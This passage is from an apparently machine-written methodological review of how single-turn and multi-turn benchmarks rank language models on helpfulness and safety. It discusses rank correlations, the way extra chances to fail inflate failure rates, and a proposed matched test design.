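| GLM-4-32B | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.58) | 6 | 1.31 (1.06 to 1.54) | 1 |

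Some of these ranks are very uncertain. In the multi-turn part, only 0.16 points separate second place from fifth, which is less than the margin of error on any of those scores. But InternLM2.5-20B scored higher than GLM-4-32B on single messages and lower in conversations, and their intervals don't overlap in either part. A ceiling effect can't explain this reversal, because even the best single-turn score was well below 2.

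The correlation is also uncertain. With 13 models, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 0.9. The figure depends heavily on the four weakest models, which took the last four places in both parts. Among the other nine, the rank correlation is only 0.20, although their scores are spread much more widely than their margins of error. Two of the four are GLM-Z1 models, which normally write out their reasoning before they answer, so the limit of 512 tokens (short pieces of text) per reply may have cut off some of their answers. Agreement between the two parts might therefore be even weaker than the correlation of 0.732.

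But conversation may not have caused this disagreement, because the two parts contain different items, and two single-turn tests with different items could also rank the models differently. For example, GLM-4-32B scored below zero on 12 of the 15 single-turn items about the commercial exploitation of minors, so it would have ranked higher on a single-turn test with fewer items of that kind. Wang and colleagues warn that the difference in average scores doesn't measure the effect of adding turns. It would be useful to compare this disagreement with how well the models' ranking on half of the single-turn situations matches their ranking on the other half.

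The judge could also have caused some of the changes. One person scored 150 of the replies and conversations and gave the same score as the judge 73% of the time. In 38 of the 40 disagreements, the judge was stricter. A judge that is equally strict with every model wouldn't change their ranking, but none of the checked material came from a GLM model, so the check can't show whether the judge scored GLM-4-32B's conversations fairly.

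QH-Bench also shows that single-turn tests can still reveal serious weaknesses if the items are hard enough. On 15 single-turn items about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person, every model scored below zero at least nine times.

In a 2026 comparison of 15 proprietary models, the security vendor Cisco found that single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked the models differently. Some models failed more often in conversations than on single prompts, and others failed less often.

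### Five chances to fail

Suppose a model gives a bad reply to 5% of messages, regardless of what came before. In a five-turn conversation it has five chances to fail, and the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ = 1 − 0.774 = 0.226

An evaluator who counts a conversation as failed if it contains any bad reply would report a failure rate of 23%, more than four times the single-turn rate, even though the conversation had no effect on the model.

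Extra chances to fail lower every model's score but don't change the models' ranking. A model that fails on 2% of messages would fail in 9.6% of five-turn conversations and would still score better than a model that fails on 5% of messages. Extra chances therefore can't explain why the ranking changed in QH-Bench. A general increase in difficulty can't explain it either, because four of the 13 models scored higher in the multi-turn part.

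Extra chances to fail raise the failure rate less if failures cluster in the same conversations, so measuring the effect is safer than calculating it. An evaluator can send the five messages in five separate chats, each with any background it needs, and record a failure if any of the five replies is bad. If 23% of these sets fail but 40% of the real conversations do, extra chances don't explain the difference.

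Harder items and stricter rubrics are more difficult to allow for. They may explain why models scored lower on DistressBench's multi-turn tasks than on its single-turn ones. The same problem affects *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions and 59.0 on their second, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The models may have become worse as the conversations went on, or the second questions may have been harder. The later turns also come from a smaller and possibly unusual group of patients, since only 40 of the 238 conversations reached a sixth question.

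### The same request with and without a conversation

In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences by giving models the same request both alone and at the end of a conversation. They took requests from AlpacaEval, an established single-turn test of chat quality, and added up to seven earlier user messages on related subjects. Every message makes sense on its own, so a model can answer the final request without seeing the earlier ones. GPT-4 wrote the replies to the earlier messages for all the models.

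Each model answered the final request twice, once within the conversation and once with the request alone. A judge, GPT-4.1, chose the better reply. If the conversation made no difference, the reply written in it would win about half the time, but for nine of the ten models it won less than half. The win rate was 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B, the lowest. Only Qwen 3 8B did better in conversation, at 53.2%.

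The request was the same and the judge compared one reply with one reply, so neither harder requests nor extra chances can explain these results. But the win rates aren't adjusted for length. A reply in a conversation might be shorter because an earlier reply already covered part of the subject, and a judge might prefer the longer standalone answer. The models were also continuing a conversation written by GPT-4 and might have imitated its weaker replies. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's replies with ones from a weaker model, the scores changed, but the ranking mostly stayed the same.

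Most models did worse in conversation, but their order barely changed. Graf and colleagues also compared each model's replies with GPT-4's standalone answers, which gives a multi-turn score comparable to the ordinary AlpacaEval score. The two scores have a rank correlation of 0.98. GPT-4.1 swapped places with GPT-5.2, and GPT-5 Nano with Qwen 3 32B, while the other six models kept their ranks. An evaluator who only wanted to rank these models by the quality of their answers would have learned almost nothing from the conversations.

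That agreement partly reflects the wide range of models, whose AlpacaEval scores run from 16% to 88%. Despite the agreement, some models cope better with a conversation than others. GPT-5 Chat had the highest score in both settings but lost to its own standalone replies more often than GPT-5.2 lost to its own.

### The same information at once or in pieces

An earlier experiment, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), tested what happens when a user reveals a task gradually. For each of six tasks, including coding, mathematics and summarising documents, the researchers split about 100 instructions into pieces. One mathematics problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the multi-turn version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then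 gives the numbers one at a time. A simulated user chooses which piece to reveal next and words it to fit the conversation.

In one study, researchers tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each instruction ten times in each of three main conditions. Scores were on average 39% lower when the information came in pieces than when the model received the original instruction.

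Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so as a control, the model was given all the pieces as a list in one message. Performance was then 95.1% of its level with the original instruction, so the new wording explains little of the drop.

Two ways of reminding the model what the user had said both raised scores, but neither brought them back to the single-message level. In one, the user repeated every piece of the task in a final message after the model had failed to solve it. In the other, each new message repeated all the earlier pieces. In both cases, the last message contained everything the model needed, so something about the earlier exchange was probably still lowering its scores.

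Laban and colleagues scored each conversation by its best answer, so a model that guessed correctly at turn 3 got full credit. Extra chances to answer therefore helped the models and can't explain the drop in multi-turn scores. In a behavioural test that fails a conversation for one bad reply, each extra reply is another chance to fail.

Models mainly became less consistent in the multi-turn tests. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's best runs (the 90th percentile) with its worst (the 10th). Scores in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. A single run of each conversation would therefore be a poor measure of how a model handles a particular task.

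As in TurnWise, the models stayed in nearly the same order. Thirteen models completed all six tasks, and their average scores in the two settings have a rank correlation of 0.95, which shows that scores can drop a lot with hardly any change in rank. The correlation is much higher than the 0.732 in QH-Bench, which used different items in its two parts. The different items may explain QH-Bench's lower correlation, but the comparison isn't conclusive because QH-Bench also measures safety, where conversation may affect models more unevenly.

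### Whether newer models still get lost

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. The problem therefore persists in newer models, though it appears smaller in the two most recent.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones because Li and colleagues graded only the final answer, used a somewhat different set of instructions and removed most of the randomness from the models' replies. GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and its drop was about 0.28 in the first. About half of a fall from 0.28 to 0.137 between the two studies would come from changes to the test rather than from progress in the models.

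Developers may also be able to train the problem away. *Found in Conversation* (2026) largely closed the gap in five models, using only the models' own single-turn behaviour as a guide to correct answers. It also notes that about 100 test instructions per task is too few to measure the recovery precisely. For systems that search documents before answering, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) identifies a further cause. Splitting a question changes what the search finds, even when the meaning stays the same.

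Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the drop. They replayed the user's messages from nearly 3,000 conversations, replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average. In a smaller sample, replacements as long as the original replies had almost the same effect, so the shorter transcript doesn't explain the improvement. Larger gains and losses may cancel out in the average, because replacing the replies removes useful work along with mistakes.

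The researchers then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. But they tried about six replacements per conversation, so if each had an independent 16% chance of improving the result, that would be enough to produce this figure. Repeated attempts can therefore make a repair look more effective, and they can also make a model look less safe.

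Real conversations may depend less on earlier turns than these experiments do. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) classified 36.4% of users' turns in real multi-turn chats as largely self-contained. A single-turn test could present those messages without omitting anything the model needs. The researchers also judged that 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies carried over something unhelpful from an earlier reply, such as an invented fact. When they retested 96 of these cases with the earlier replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length, none was judged to have the problem. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can't carry over an invented fact that is no longer in the conversation.

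### A test of safety with matched requests

TurnWise and the experiments with split instructions test helpfulness or capability, so they don't show whether a conversation makes a model more likely to flatter a user or help with something harmful. CarryOnBench, introduced in *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It starts with 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. For example, a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media may be taking a marketing course.

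The researchers tested 14 models in four conditions. Two used a single message, which contained either the request alone or the request and its purpose. The other two were conversations with a simulated user. In one, the user explained the purpose over several turns, and in the other, the user complained, reworded the request or made empty remarks but never explained the purpose. One judge rated how harmful each reply was, and another checked how much of the harmless information that the user needed was in the reply.

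Three of the models gave harmful first replies at nearly the same rate. The conversations averaged four replies, so the table also shows the failure rate that four independent tries would produce.

| Model | Harmful first replies | Expected from four independent tries | Conversations with a harmful reply, purpose explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9% | 28% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.8% | 28% | 27.0% |
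| Qwen3-235B | 7.8% | 28% | 54.2% |

The first replies did not show these differences. GPT-5-mini's result is about what repeated chances alone would produce, but Qwen3-235B's is nearly twice as high and Claude Haiku 4.5's is less than half as high. This is better evidence for multi-turn safety tests than the changes of rank in QH-Bench, because all the conversations begin with the same requests. It is still imperfect, because the simulated user adapted its later messages to each model's replies instead of just repeating the first one.

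Conversations in which the user never explains the purpose help to separate the effect of new information from the effect of extra chances. On a scale from 1 to 5, the worst reply in Qwen3-235B's conversations had an average harm score of 2.3 when the user never explained the purpose and 3.6 when the user did. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 1.7 and 2.1. Both kinds of conversation gave the models a similar number of chances, so the increases probably come from what the user said.

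A better single-turn test could have captured some of this. Across the 14 models, average harm scores for the bare request have a rank correlation of 0.63 with those for conversations in which the user explained the purpose. The correlation rises to 0.78 when the single message includes the purpose. With so few models, the increase could be due to chance, but it suggests that part of the apparent effect of conversation came from the added information about the user's purpose.

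Zheng and colleagues also report that 13 of the 14 models gave more useful information in conversations than in reply to a single message that stated the purpose. They take this as a sign that the accumulated context helped. But they counted information from any reply in a conversation, and several replies can cover more of a checklist than one. To test their explanation, they could state the purpose in the first message and then have the user simply ask for more.

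They also argue that a firm refusal at the start gives no lasting safety advantage, because conversations ended with similar harm scores whether the first reply was a refusal or a useful answer. Yet in their own statistical model, a more harmful first reply predicted a more harmful conversation. Both results can hold because the first comparison grouped replies by usefulness, not harm. First replies are therefore still informative about safety, even though they did not reveal the large difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B.

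### What a matched behavioural test would need

A behavioural version of these experiments would have to keep the user's words, the rubric and the number of chances the same. Simulated users make this difficult because their messages aren't known in advance. The evaluator could record the conversation first, then give the same model all the user's messages in a single prompt. Running that prompt in a new chat for each reply in the conversation would match the number of chances. The model could also answer the recorded messages again in order, with neutral text in place of its earlier replies.

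Suppose a model fails on 5% of the combined prompts when each is run once, and fails at least once on 15% of them when each is run five times. It fails in 35% of the recorded five-turn conversations, but in only 20% when neutral text replaces its earlier replies. Of the 30-point increase from 5% to 35%, 10 points would come from the extra chances to fail and 20 from the conversation. Fifteen of those 20 points would depend on the model's own earlier replies.

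A single prompt can't exactly reproduce a multi-turn conversation, even if it contains the same user messages. If a user reveals a dangerous plan over five turns, a prompt that combines all five messages reveals it at once, and a model may refuse because the danger is obvious. A single prompt also can't reproduce the pressure from a user who keeps asking after each refusal. An evaluator could measure the effect of gradual disclosure separately by testing the model on a series of single prompts, each containing the user's messages up to a given turn.

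Detecting large effects would take fairly few cases. By Miller's sample-size formula, reliably distinguishing failure rates of 15% and 35% takes about 70 independent cases in each condition. Detecting small differences between leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, would take many more, and a test with many scores at the floor, like CoMPASS, could still miss them. Matching the conditions would help an evaluator explain a difference between models, but it wouldn't make a small difference easier to find.
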